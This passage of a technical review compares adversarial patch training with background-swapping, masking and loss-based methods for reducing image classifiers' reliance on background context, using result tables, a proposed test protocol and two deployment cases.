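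The researchers found the same pattern when they minimised the loss numerically for a model with two object features and three background features. They measured reliance on the background as the background features' share of the squared weights. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share rose with the attacker's budget. In larger models under strong ℓ1 attacks, it levelled off at the proportion of features that were background, which means the weights had become equal. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model used the background only when the researchers scaled up the background features. When they then broke the correlation between object and background, models that could use both lost more accuracy than models restricted to the object.

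The formula does not prove that reliance on the background always rises, since that depends on how the features correlate. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* also acknowledges that object and background features can overlap in practice, whereas the model keeps them separate.

The last three rows of the table extend the argument to patches. Training with patches that can land anywhere, or only on the object, encourages the model to use the background, while patches that land only on the background encourage it to use the object. This supports keeping patches off the object. However, off-object training would most likely fail because the model learned separate rules for patched and unpatched images, and the analysis leaves this out because a linear model cannot learn separate rules.

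### Background gaps in adversarially trained networks

The researchers also tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. These were ResNets with 18 or 50 layers, trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five perturbation budgets for each attack type. The table shows how many did worse than ordinary networks.

| Measure | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
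| Larger gap between common and rare pairings on Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps generally grew with the budget. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The ℓ∞ results are close to an even split, which fits the theory's prediction that this kind of training increases reliance only under some conditions.

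Part of the increase in the background gap may come from weaker recognition in general, since Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to have larger gaps. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget was 56.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. Comparing each network with an ordinary one of similar accuracy would help separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy.

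The researchers partly addressed this problem with two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise and blur to whole images, which leaves objects in their usual settings, and ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes from unusual angles. Compared with ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks kept about the same proportion of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C but a smaller proportion on ObjectNet. This suggests that they are specifically weak when the usual associations no longer hold. The researchers attribute this weakness to spurious features, but the unusual angles also change how the objects look.

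The Waterbirds test shows what features are available to a classifier more than how much the original classifier relied on the background. The researchers froze each network's features and trained only a new final layer, using data in which 95% of the birds appeared on matching backgrounds. The new layer could learn to use the background even if the original network had given it little weight.

Some networks also became less dependent on backgrounds. Among wider versions of the ResNet-50, the largest ℓ2 budget increased the gap by half, but some networks had smaller gaps than the ordinarily trained one. The researchers suggest that less accurate networks may have less accuracy to lose. They also say their theory cannot explain why ℓ∞ training would reduce reliance on backgrounds below that of ordinary training.

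### Robust accuracy that comes from the background

Context can also raise robust accuracy, so robust accuracy is a misleading measure of what information a network uses. The researchers demonstrated this by tinting CIFAR-10 images. In the strongest version, they made 95% of the images in five classes slightly redder and 95% of those in the other five slightly greener, and gave the rest the opposite tint. The test images had the same pattern.

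Ordinary networks trained on the more strongly tinted data were more accurate under norm-bounded attack. This advantage was up to four times as large as on unaltered images. Tint is a property of the whole image, so the researchers also tried backgrounds. They fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 composites with either same-class or random-class backgrounds and tested each on the same kind. Informative (same-class) backgrounds raised accuracy in every network, nearly always by more under attack than without one.

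The same could happen with patches that cover part of the object, so testing patch robustness only on typical photographs would favor classifiers that rely on context.

### Coarse and fine changes

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, tested classifiers on visible but plausible changes to images, such as a different object shape or a darker sky. They made these changes with BigGAN, an image-generating network whose early layers control broad features and whose later layers control texture and colour. They altered the activity in different layers and searched for the smallest change that made a classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label.

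The table gives the average size of that change. A larger number means the classifier was harder to fool, but the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | Coarse changes | Medium changes | Fine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 adversarial training | 33 | 21 | 141 |
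| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 much harder to fool with fine changes but easier to fool with coarse ones, which needed to be only about a third as large as before. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained classifiers have to depend more on coarse features because the attack used in training disrupts fine ones.

A meadow is a coarse feature, so this could help to explain the larger background gaps, but the outline of a cow is coarse too. The researchers use "context-sensitive" to describe changes that suit the contents of the image, and these can affect the object, its surroundings or both. In their example of a volcano that a classifier labels "goldfish", the sky darkens and lava erupts. The study therefore shows a shift from fine to coarse features, but not from object to context.

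### When small perturbations help

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* gives conditions under which adversarial training reduces reliance on a misleading feature. It models two features, one that always agrees with the label and a misleading one that agrees with it in only a fraction ζ of the training data. The researchers trained a linear classifier, used it to compute a perturbation for every training example, and then trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They tested both classifiers on data in which the misleading feature was uninformative.

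Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced data when the misleading feature was only moderately correlated with the label, and also when the correlation was strong but the reliable feature separated the classes more clearly. When the correlation was strong and the misleading feature separated the classes more clearly, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations made the classifier worse.

One possible reason is that an ℓ∞ perturbation shifts both features by the same amount, which removes a larger share of the weaker signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each feature averages 1 when it agrees with the label and −1 when it does not. If the misleading feature agrees 60% of the time, its average signal is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A shift of 0.1 removes half of that but only a tenth of the reliable feature's signal, which is 1. If the misleading feature agrees 95% of the time, its average signal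 is 0.9, so the same shift weakens both features about equally.

The experiments used only artificial data with two numerical features, although training with new perturbations at every step gave similar results. Grass may well be both the clearer feature and strongly correlated with cows, and the perturbations did harm when both conditions held. Patches with unlimited contrast also differ greatly from the small perturbations that helped.

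### Adversarial training that subtracts the background

Two related methods are designed to keep adversarial training from increasing reliance on backgrounds. Both build on UIAT, which alters each image slightly to make the network more confident in the right class. UIAT uses the resulting very confident predictions as training targets, so that the network learns to give similar scores to the adversarial version of the image.

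Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found that these confident predictions came with attribution maps that covered more of the background. Their method, DHAT, therefore removes the background's contribution from the target. It runs the network on only the parts of the altered image that a Grad-CAM map marks as unimportant, then subtracts the resulting class scores z_B from the scores z for the whole image. A second loss term discourages z from pointing in the same direction as z_B.

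Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, argue that subtracting all of the background also discards useful context. When they removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, some classes lost accuracy and others gained. Their method, HICAT, subtracts only a share w of the background's scores:

$$z^* = z - w\,z_B, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

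A small network estimates w for each image. DHAT corresponds to w = 1.

The table gives results for a wide 28-layer ResNet. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of norm-bounded attacks.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 62.6% | 40.2% | 82.9% | 52.2% |
| DHAT | 65.9% | 41.7% | 84.0% | 53.1% |
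| HICAT | 67.1% | 42.9% | 85.9% | 54.6% |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, HICAT needed only about 3% more computation per epoch than UIAT. Estimating w for each image seems to matter, since fixing it at ½ gave 83.5% clean and 53.0% robust accuracy. Getting better masks by replacing Grad-CAM with the segmentation model SAM raised robust accuracy to 56.1%.

These gains are in accuracy, and neither paper's main results include the background gap or worst-group accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report how much robust accuracy drops between training and test images, and treat a large drop as a sign of spurious correlations. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 3.5 points for DHAT and 7.9 for UIAT. But a link between cows and grass that holds equally in both sets would cause no drop, so this measure reflects overfitting more than dependence on natural context. DHAT's attribution maps also overlapped less with the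 background, but the researchers defined the background as the regions with low values on such a map, so that evidence is partly circular.

HICAT's way of estimating w has a further problem. Luo and colleagues train the estimator on a score that compares a classifier's confidence in the right class on the whole image with its confidence after noise replaces the object. If confidence is higher on the whole image, the score is close to +1, so the method treats the background as helpful and w is close to 0. But replacing a cow on a beach with noise would also lower confidence in "cow", so the method would treat the beach as helpful. The better results may therefore come from something other than distinguishing helpful from misleading context.

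### A protocol for testing transfer

A direct test would train otherwise identical networks in four ways and measure patch robustness and context dependence in each.

| Training | Added to half of the images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | Baseline |
| Random pixels | A square of random pixels beside the object | Shows the effect of more varied images and hidden scenery |
| On-object patches | An optimised patch covering part of the object | Shows the effect of patch training in general |
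| Off-object patches | An optimised patch beside the object | The method under test |

The four networks should have the same architecture, starting weights, image order, number of updates, patch size and amount of tuning. Every image should have room for a patch beside the object, because otherwise the off-object network would train on different images. The tester should choose settings and stopping points by clean accuracy on a separate set of images, since choosing them by the background gap would make that gap look smaller than it is.

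ImageNet-9 is well suited to measuring the background gap, and Waterbirds to measuring worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the tester should train the whole network with patches. If the tester added patches only on ImageNet and then fitted an ordinary final layer on Waterbirds, that layer could relearn the link between birds and backgrounds.

The results should include these scores:

- Clean accuracy on the original photographs.
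- Accuracy under patch attack, with separate results for patches on and beside the object. The attack needs at least 1,000 updates and several restarts.
- Accuracy under patch attack on random-class backgrounds, where context cannot help.
- The background gap, along with the two accuracies behind it.
- Worst-group accuracy, along with the accuracy of every group.

The tester should also measure the background gap with an optimised patch added beside the object in both sets of composites. If the gap is much smaller with the patch than without it, the network gives context less weight mainly when a patch is present.

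One trained network of each kind is not enough. If the background gap varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), it would take about ten runs of each kind of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between two kinds at the 5% significance level. Three runs of each could give a first estimate of the real variation. Using the same starting weights and image order for all four networks in a run lets the tester compare them directly, which may reduce the number of runs needed.

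### Reading the results

The table lists the main patterns. The comparison with random pixels matters most.

| Result of off-object patch training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More robust to patches than with random pixels, smaller gap, higher accuracy on random-class backgrounds and in the worst group | Patch robustness carried over to natural context |
| More robust to patches, same gap | The network recognises patches and still relies on natural context |
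| More robust to patches, larger gap | The network relies more on the scenery that patches left visible |
| Smaller gap, but lower accuracy on both kinds of composite | The network recognises composites less well |
| Smaller gap than normal training, but no smaller than with random pixels | Hidden scenery or more varied images helped, and optimisation did not |
| No more robust to patches than with random pixels | The patch training failed, so the test cannot show whether robustness carries over |

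A smaller gap between accuracy on same-class and random-class backgrounds is evidence of transfer only if accuracy on random-class backgrounds rises. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 scored 73.8% on same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random-class backgrounds, a gap of about 20 points. If patch training changed these scores to 65% and 50%, the gap would shrink to 15 points even though the network did worse on both.

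In the linear example, on-object patches make the background more useful, so the network trained on them should have a larger gap than the one trained on off-object patches. If both kinds of patch reduce the gap equally, keeping patches off the object probably didn't cause the reduction.

The background gap may also shrink on ImageNet-9 without any improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In that case, too few training images may be patched to offset the strong link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. In the two-cue example, if the context cue is right 99% of the time, more than 9% of the images must be patched before the object outweighs it, compared with 5.3% if the cue is right 95% of the time. The tester can repeat the Waterbirds training with more patched images. If worst-group accuracy still does not improve while patch robustness stays high, the network has probably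 learned a separate rule for patches.

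## Choosing between patch training and other corrections

Patch training affects a classifier's use of natural context only indirectly, if at all. Other corrections act on the surroundings directly, by replacing them, hiding them or limiting how much they can add to a class score. Most of these methods don't require generating attacks, so they take less compute, but researchers have rarely tested whether they also protect against patches.

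### Automated background swapping

AutoBackSwap, the method in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trains a classifier on composites that put each object on a background from another image. It makes them in three steps:

1. **Detect.** A small network divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid and estimates which squares contain part of the object. It learns this from a few hundred images in which a person has marked the squares.
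2. **Infill.** The program removes the object, and an image-generating network fills the hole with invented scenery.
3. **Paste.** The program picks a class at random, then a random background from that class. It rotates, resizes and shifts the object before pasting it on.

The program applies two thresholds to the detector's output. When it cuts out the object, it keeps only the squares that almost certainly contain it, so the cutout includes little background. When it makes the hole, it removes every square that might contain the object, because a leftover wing could lead the infilling network to draw another bird. Once trained, the classifier works on ordinary images without masks.

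Patch training raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 93.0% when the training set included the rare pairings of bird and background, and from 33.4% to 92.2% when it didn't. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, reached 82.2% with the rare pairings but only 27.6% without them, because there were no images of those pairings to give more weight to. An earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which needs a mask for every training image, reached 79.1% without the rare pairings.

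One person marked the 287 images for the Waterbirds detector in a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image. Filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of invented scenery lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Errors in the marking mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when the marks covered only squares entirely inside the bird, but barely changed when they included every square the bird touched. Marking too much is therefore safer than marking too little, as with the masks for directed adversarial training.

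Waterbirds favors this method because its test images are also made by pasting birds onto scenery. The researchers also tested the method on two datasets of generated images that involve no pasting. On a dataset of four kinds of vehicle, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds, it rose from 51.3% to 64.3% in the hardest version but did not improve in the easiest. None of the three datasets consists of ordinary photographs, so the gain on ordinary photographs could be quite different.

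The same study suggests that arbitrary changes to training images may not help much. One comparison network trained with altered colours, blends of two images, and rectangles copied from one image into another. When trained without the rare pairings, it had a worst-group accuracy of 15.9%, less than half that of ordinary training. The researchers suspect that these changes strengthened the network's reliance on backgrounds, but they did not test the three changes separately.

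### Context-regularised cross-entropy

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* leaves the images alone and changes the loss. The method, CR-CE, first estimates how much each position in the image contributes to each class score. If F_c(i,j) is the value of feature c at position (i,j) in the last convolutional layer, and f_k is the score of class k, the contribution is

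$$a_k(i,j) = \sum_c \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial F_c(i,j)}\,F_c(i,j)$$

In a network that averages its last features and then applies a linear layer, these contributions add up to f_k, apart from any constant term.

The contributions to a single class can still be misleading. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a position could contribute heavily to "cow" and equally to every other class without affecting the answer. CR-CE therefore compares the right class y with each class k:

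$$C_k(i,j) = a_y(i,j) - a_k(i,j)$$

A positive value means that the position favours the right class over class k. The loss for one image is

$$\ell = \log \sum_k \exp\left(\sum_{i,j}\Big[-o_{ij}\,C_k(i,j) + (1-o_{ij})\,\big|C_k(i,j)\big|\Big]\right)$$

where o is the object mask, shrunk to the size of the feature map. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form, but with −C_k(i,j) at every position. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a meadow that supports "cow" lowers the loss. Under CR-CE, any contribution from the meadow raises it, whether it supports the right answer or a wrong one, so the network does best by bringing that contribution to zero.

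In the two-cue example, when both cues point to the right class, the object contributes 2.20 and the context 2.94. The ordinary loss is 0.006 with the context and 0.105 without it, so training favours using the context. Under CR-CE, the loss is 1.13 with the context and 0.105 without it.

The researchers tested CR-CE on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no rare pairings, using a ResNet-50 with a finer final feature map of 14 by 14 positions. Accuracy on birds in the wrong setting rose from 38.4% to 79.1%, while accuracy on birds in their usual setting fell from 98.5% to 94.4%. On ImageNet-BG, which consists of ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 76.8%, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. If all errors are equally serious, CR-CE is worthwhile on Waterbirds when more than about 9% of images have misleading context,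 and on ImageNet when more than about 34% do.

The loss of useful context was larger on Hard ImageNet, where objects fill only 14% of the image on average. With the object greyed out, the network classified 37.1% of images correctly, down from 81.2% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on intact images also fell, from 95.8% to 88.5%.

CR-CE adds little computation. The longest ImageNet run took 6.1 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for ordinary training. CR-CE also needs a mask for every training image, but a segmentation model can supply these. To test the effect of mask quality, the researchers shifted, rotated and resized the masks until they overlapped the originals by only about 50%. They describe the resulting drops in accuracy as minor, which is fair for Waterbirds, where accuracy in the wrong setting fell from 79.1% to 76.1%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, however, it fell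 from 88.7% to 80.6%, barely above the 79.8% for ordinary training.

The method doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers, which mix information from all parts of the image. Convolutional networks have the same problem to a lesser extent, since features at the bird's position may already contain information about the water around it. This problem also limits the gradient penalty of Saha and colleagues.

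### Hiding the background

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured the effect of this mixing. They trained classifiers to name 200 bird species from ordinary photographs, then tested them on the same species with new backgrounds. They either blacked out the background in the image or set the background positions to zero in the network's last features.

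With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, blacking out the background in the image raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 76.2% to 87.0%, while masking it in the features raised accuracy only to 78.4%. The features over the bird probably already contained some information about the scenery, which suggests that CR-CE cannot remove all context dependence either.

Masking the image did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it requires a mask for every image the classifier is used on. In a separate experiment, Aniraj and colleagues trained only the last layer of ConvNeXt-B on masked images. On new backgrounds, the model scored 80.1% when the test images were also masked but 67.2% when they were not, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training. A vision transformer kept more of the benefit without masks, scoring 82.2%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training.

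### Contrastive training on swapped backgrounds

Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, also swap backgrounds, but train the network to represent an object in the same way wherever it appears. For each training image x, the program makes a copy x⁺ with a background from another class. It also collects 32 images xᵢ⁻ whose backgrounds come from x's own class but whose objects come from other classes. The extra loss is

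$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where s measures how similar the network's features are for two images, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. A dog on grass and the same dog on sand must therefore have similar features, while a dog on grass and a bird on grass must not. To save computation, the program reuses composites from earlier batches as the xᵢ⁻.

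The table compares four ResNet-50s on ImageNet-9. CLAD+ also trains the network to name the object in each swapped copy.

| Training | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 87.5% | 73.4% | 14.1 |
| Random-class backgrounds only | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 0.4 |
| CLAD | 95.9% | 90.1% | 87.5% | 2.6 |
| CLAD+ | 95.6% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 1.2 |

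CLAD narrowed the gap by raising accuracy on random-class backgrounds, so the smaller gap is not just a result of worse recognition. But training on random-class backgrounds alone did nearly as well on those backgrounds. CLAD's clearest advantage is that it preserved accuracy on the original photographs.

The test may favour CLAD, because Wang and colleagues made their training composites with the same cutting tool as the test composites. When they used a different tool, CLAD+'s score on random-class backgrounds fell only from 89.3% to 88.3%, so pasting flaws shared with the test explain little of the gain.

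### Adding and removing neighbouring objects

Replacing the background doesn't remove a neighbouring object if the mask includes both objects. When a network relies on a neighbouring object, such as a person beside skis, changing which objects appear together is a more direct correction.

Gairola and colleagues pasted extra objects into COCO training images. Existing methods choose these objects at random, but their sampling rule favours objects that seldom appear with the largest object a already in the image. The probability of choosing class j is

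$$P(j\mid a) \propto \exp\left(3.5\cdot\frac{1-\text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}\right)$$

For classes that never appear with a, the fraction is set to 1. Such a class is about 21 times as likely to be chosen as one with an NPMI of 0.74, the value in the earlier example. The researchers used this rule only in the last part of training, together with a small number of generated scenes. They then averaged the resulting network's weights with those of the network they started from.

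With DINOv3, random pasting produced most of the improvement. On generated scenes with atypical neighbours, the model's score averaged 67.5% after ordinary training, 94.4% with random pasting and 95.5% with the new rule. On real photographs, the three scores were 74.3%, 76.1% and 76.8%. The real photographs are the more reliable test because the same program generated both the training scenes and the generated test scenes. On those photographs, the new rule scored only 2.5 points higher than ordinary training.

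A smaller gap can again be misleading, because it can result from lower scores. Mosaic, which stitches several training images into one, reduced the gap between the detector Co-DINO's scores with typical and atypical neighbours from 9.2 to 6.4 points, but it did so by lowering the score by 7.1 points with typical neighbours and 4.3 with atypical ones.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz took the opposite approach in their 2019 paper *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. They removed selected objects from photographs, filled the holes, and trained on the edited images as well as the originals. They report better results on objects that appear out of context and no loss on regular images. The method needs masks for the companion objects and a program that fills the holes without adding new visual cues.

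### Correcting known and unknown cues

A team that cannot retrain its classifier can still remove particular cues. SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, uses the components that they had identified as spurious for each ImageNet class, such as the one for bird feeders. It subtracts their positive contributions from the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

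S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, and α_l(x) is the contribution of component l. If a feeder adds 3 to the score for "hummingbird", SpuFix subtracts those 3 points and keeps the evidence from the bird.

Labelling the components for all 1,000 classes took a person about 13 hours. The labels also work for other ImageNet classifiers, because the program can find the direction in each new network's features that best matches each original component. Neuhaus and colleagues report that SpuFix consistently reduced dependence on the spurious features with negligible effect on test accuracy. It cannot correct reliance on cues that nobody has identified, and any new classes must be labelled too.

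*BiasAdv*, published by Lim and colleagues in 2023, is for cases where nobody knows the misleading cue. Of these methods, it is the closest to patch training, because it optimises an attack. It trains one classifier to rely on whatever shortcut is in the data. It then alters images so that this classifier mislabels them but the main classifier still labels them correctly, and adds them to the main classifier's training set. Lim and colleagues report gains on four benchmarks. The method needs no masks or context labels, but it does need a second network and repeated attacks. It also depends on the first classifier having learned the misleading cue rather than a useful one.

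### Which results are comparable

The table gives the main results. Scores are comparable only between rows with the same letter, which share a test, a model and a baseline. "Swapped copies" means ordinary training with one background-swapped copy of each image added, as the CR-CE researchers tested it.

| Group | Method | Dataset and measure | Model | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
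| A | AutoBackSwap | Waterbirds, no rare pairings in training, worst group | ResNet-50 | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| A | Chang and colleagues' method | Same | ResNet-50 | 33.4% | 79.1% |
| B | CR-CE | Waterbirds, no rare pairings in training, all birds in the wrong setting | ResNet-50, finer map | 38.4% | 79.1% |
| B | Swapped copies | Same | Same | 38.4% | 92.7% |
| B | CR-CE and swapped copies | Same | Same | 38.4% | 93.4% |
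| C | CR-CE | Spawrious, hardest version, accuracy | ResNet-50, finer map | 79.8% | 88.7% |
| C | Swapped copies | Same | Same | 79.8% | 32.2% |
| C | CR-CE and swapped copies | Same | Same | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| D | CR-CE | ImageNet-BG, accuracy | ResNet-50, finer map | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| D | Swapped copies | Same | Same | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| D | CR-CE and swapped copies | Same | Same | 74.7% | 74.8% |
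| E | AutoBackSwap | Spawrious, hardest version, accuracy | ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 85.7% |
| F | CLAD+ | ImageNet-9, random-class backgrounds | ResNet-50 | 73.4% | 89.3% |
| G | Background masked in the image | 200 bird species, new backgrounds | ConvNeXt-B | 76.2% | 87.0% |
| H | Atypical objects pasted in | COCO, atypical neighbours, F1 score | DINOv3 | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| I | Patch training, four-direction search | CIFAR-10, patch attack | 20-layer ResNet | 0.0% | 54.9% |

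Groups C and E seem to contradict each other, since swapping backgrounds greatly reduced accuracy on Spawrious in one study and raised it by 11 points in the other. The two studies may have used different "hardest" versions of Spawrious, because the dataset's paper and its code assign the difficulty names differently.

The training sets also differed. AutoBackSwap trains only on composites, whereas the CR-CE researchers kept all the original images, in which the setting still narrows the breed to two of the four. A network that can recognise composites could learn one rule for them and another for originals, just as it could with recognisable patches. On Waterbirds the originals are composites too, so the swapped copies would be hard to tell from them. This could explain why the copies helped on Waterbirds and not on Spawrious, but not why accuracy on Spawrious fell to 32.2%, not far above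 the 25% expected from guessing.

### A wildlife classifier at new sites

Suppose a classifier has learned to identify animals in images from fixed cameras at ten sites and will now be used at five others. The vegetation, ground and camera angles will change, but nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Background swapping is the best first choice because it breaks the link between species and site, even if each species appears at only one site in training.

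Fixed cameras also make swapping easier because they often record frames with no animal, which can replace the invented backgrounds. Empty frames from the new sites are especially useful, since they need no species labels. The program should paste animals photographed by day into daytime frames and those photographed at night into night-time frames, because mismatched colours would make the pasted animals stand out. If habitat is a reliable clue to the species, the program can limit swaps to places where the animal could live.

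At the rate for Waterbirds, marking 400 images to train a detector would take about six hours. A team with masks for all its images could compare swapping with CR-CE, but distant animals may be too small for CR-CE. In an image 224 pixels wide, each position in a seven-by-seven feature map covers a width of 32 pixels, so a position marked "animal" may contain mostly grass. Masking the background when the classifier is in use is riskier at a new site, because the classifier receives an all-black image if the detector misses the animal.

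Patch training is hard to justify here. It takes many times as much computation as ordinary training, and no study has shown that it makes a classifier less dependent on scenery. None of the studies in the table tested their methods on wildlife camera images, though, so the team should leave all images from several sites out of training and measure accuracy on each site.

### A sign classifier exposed to stickers

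The second case is a traffic-sign classifier that someone may attack with printed stickers. Neither background swapping nor CR-CE addresses this threat, because a sticker on the sign lies inside the object mask. Background swapping would keep the sticker along with the sign, and CR-CE would treat the sticker's contribution as evidence from the object.

Patch training defends against adversarial stickers, and it worked well on the German traffic signs that Rao and colleagues used. Unlike patches meant to reduce context dependence, these training patches should be allowed to cover part of the sign. They should not hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, because a network can't learn to recognize a number that is covered. If stickers may also appear on the pole or a nearby board, some patches should go beside the sign.

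As with any patch-trained classifier, the team should also test on unfamiliar kinds of patch. If the team needs a guarantee, PatchCleanser can provide one for some images, as long as the vehicle can run the extra forward passes in time. If the stickers are only ordinary litter and graffiti, photographs of signs with real stickers may be enough, and the team should test the existing classifier on them first.

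### Combining methods

Combining methods makes sense when separate tests reveal separate problems. For example, the sign classifier might fail under patch attack and also infer the speed limit from the type of road. Patch training would address the first problem and background swapping the second. The program should swap the background first and then optimise the patch on the new image, because a patch optimised on the original may not work there.

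Swapping backgrounds could also stop a network from using the rest of the meadow to offset a patch placed off the object, because a background from a random class doesn't support the correct class.

CR-CE could have a similar effect. When a patch favours a wrong class, C is negative, so −C equals |C| and CR-CE treats the patch as ordinary cross-entropy does. When the meadow favours the right class, CR-CE penalises its contribution, whereas ordinary cross-entropy rewards it. The network would then have to offset the patch's effect with evidence from the object. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has tested it.

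Tests of combined corrections give reason for caution. Combining CR-CE with swapped copies did worse than CR-CE alone on both Spawrious and ImageNet-BG, although the CR-CE researchers say that the two combine readily. On Waterbirds, the combination did only 0.7 points better than swapped copies alone, which is within the variation between runs.

They also suggest that CR-CE makes networks more robust to adversarial changes in context, but they did not test any patch attacks. The studies of AutoBackSwap, CLAD, background masking and pasted objects did not report any such tests either. The gradient penalty of Saha and colleagues did reduce the harm from off-object patches, so limiting the use of context may help against some attacks. However, they tested it on a detector and did not replace any backgrounds.

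A team that wants to combine swapping with patch training should therefore also train a network with each method alone, and measure both robust accuracy and the background gap. If the combined network relies on backgrounds at least as much as the one trained with swapping alone, patch training is worth adding only where someone might attack the classifier with patches.
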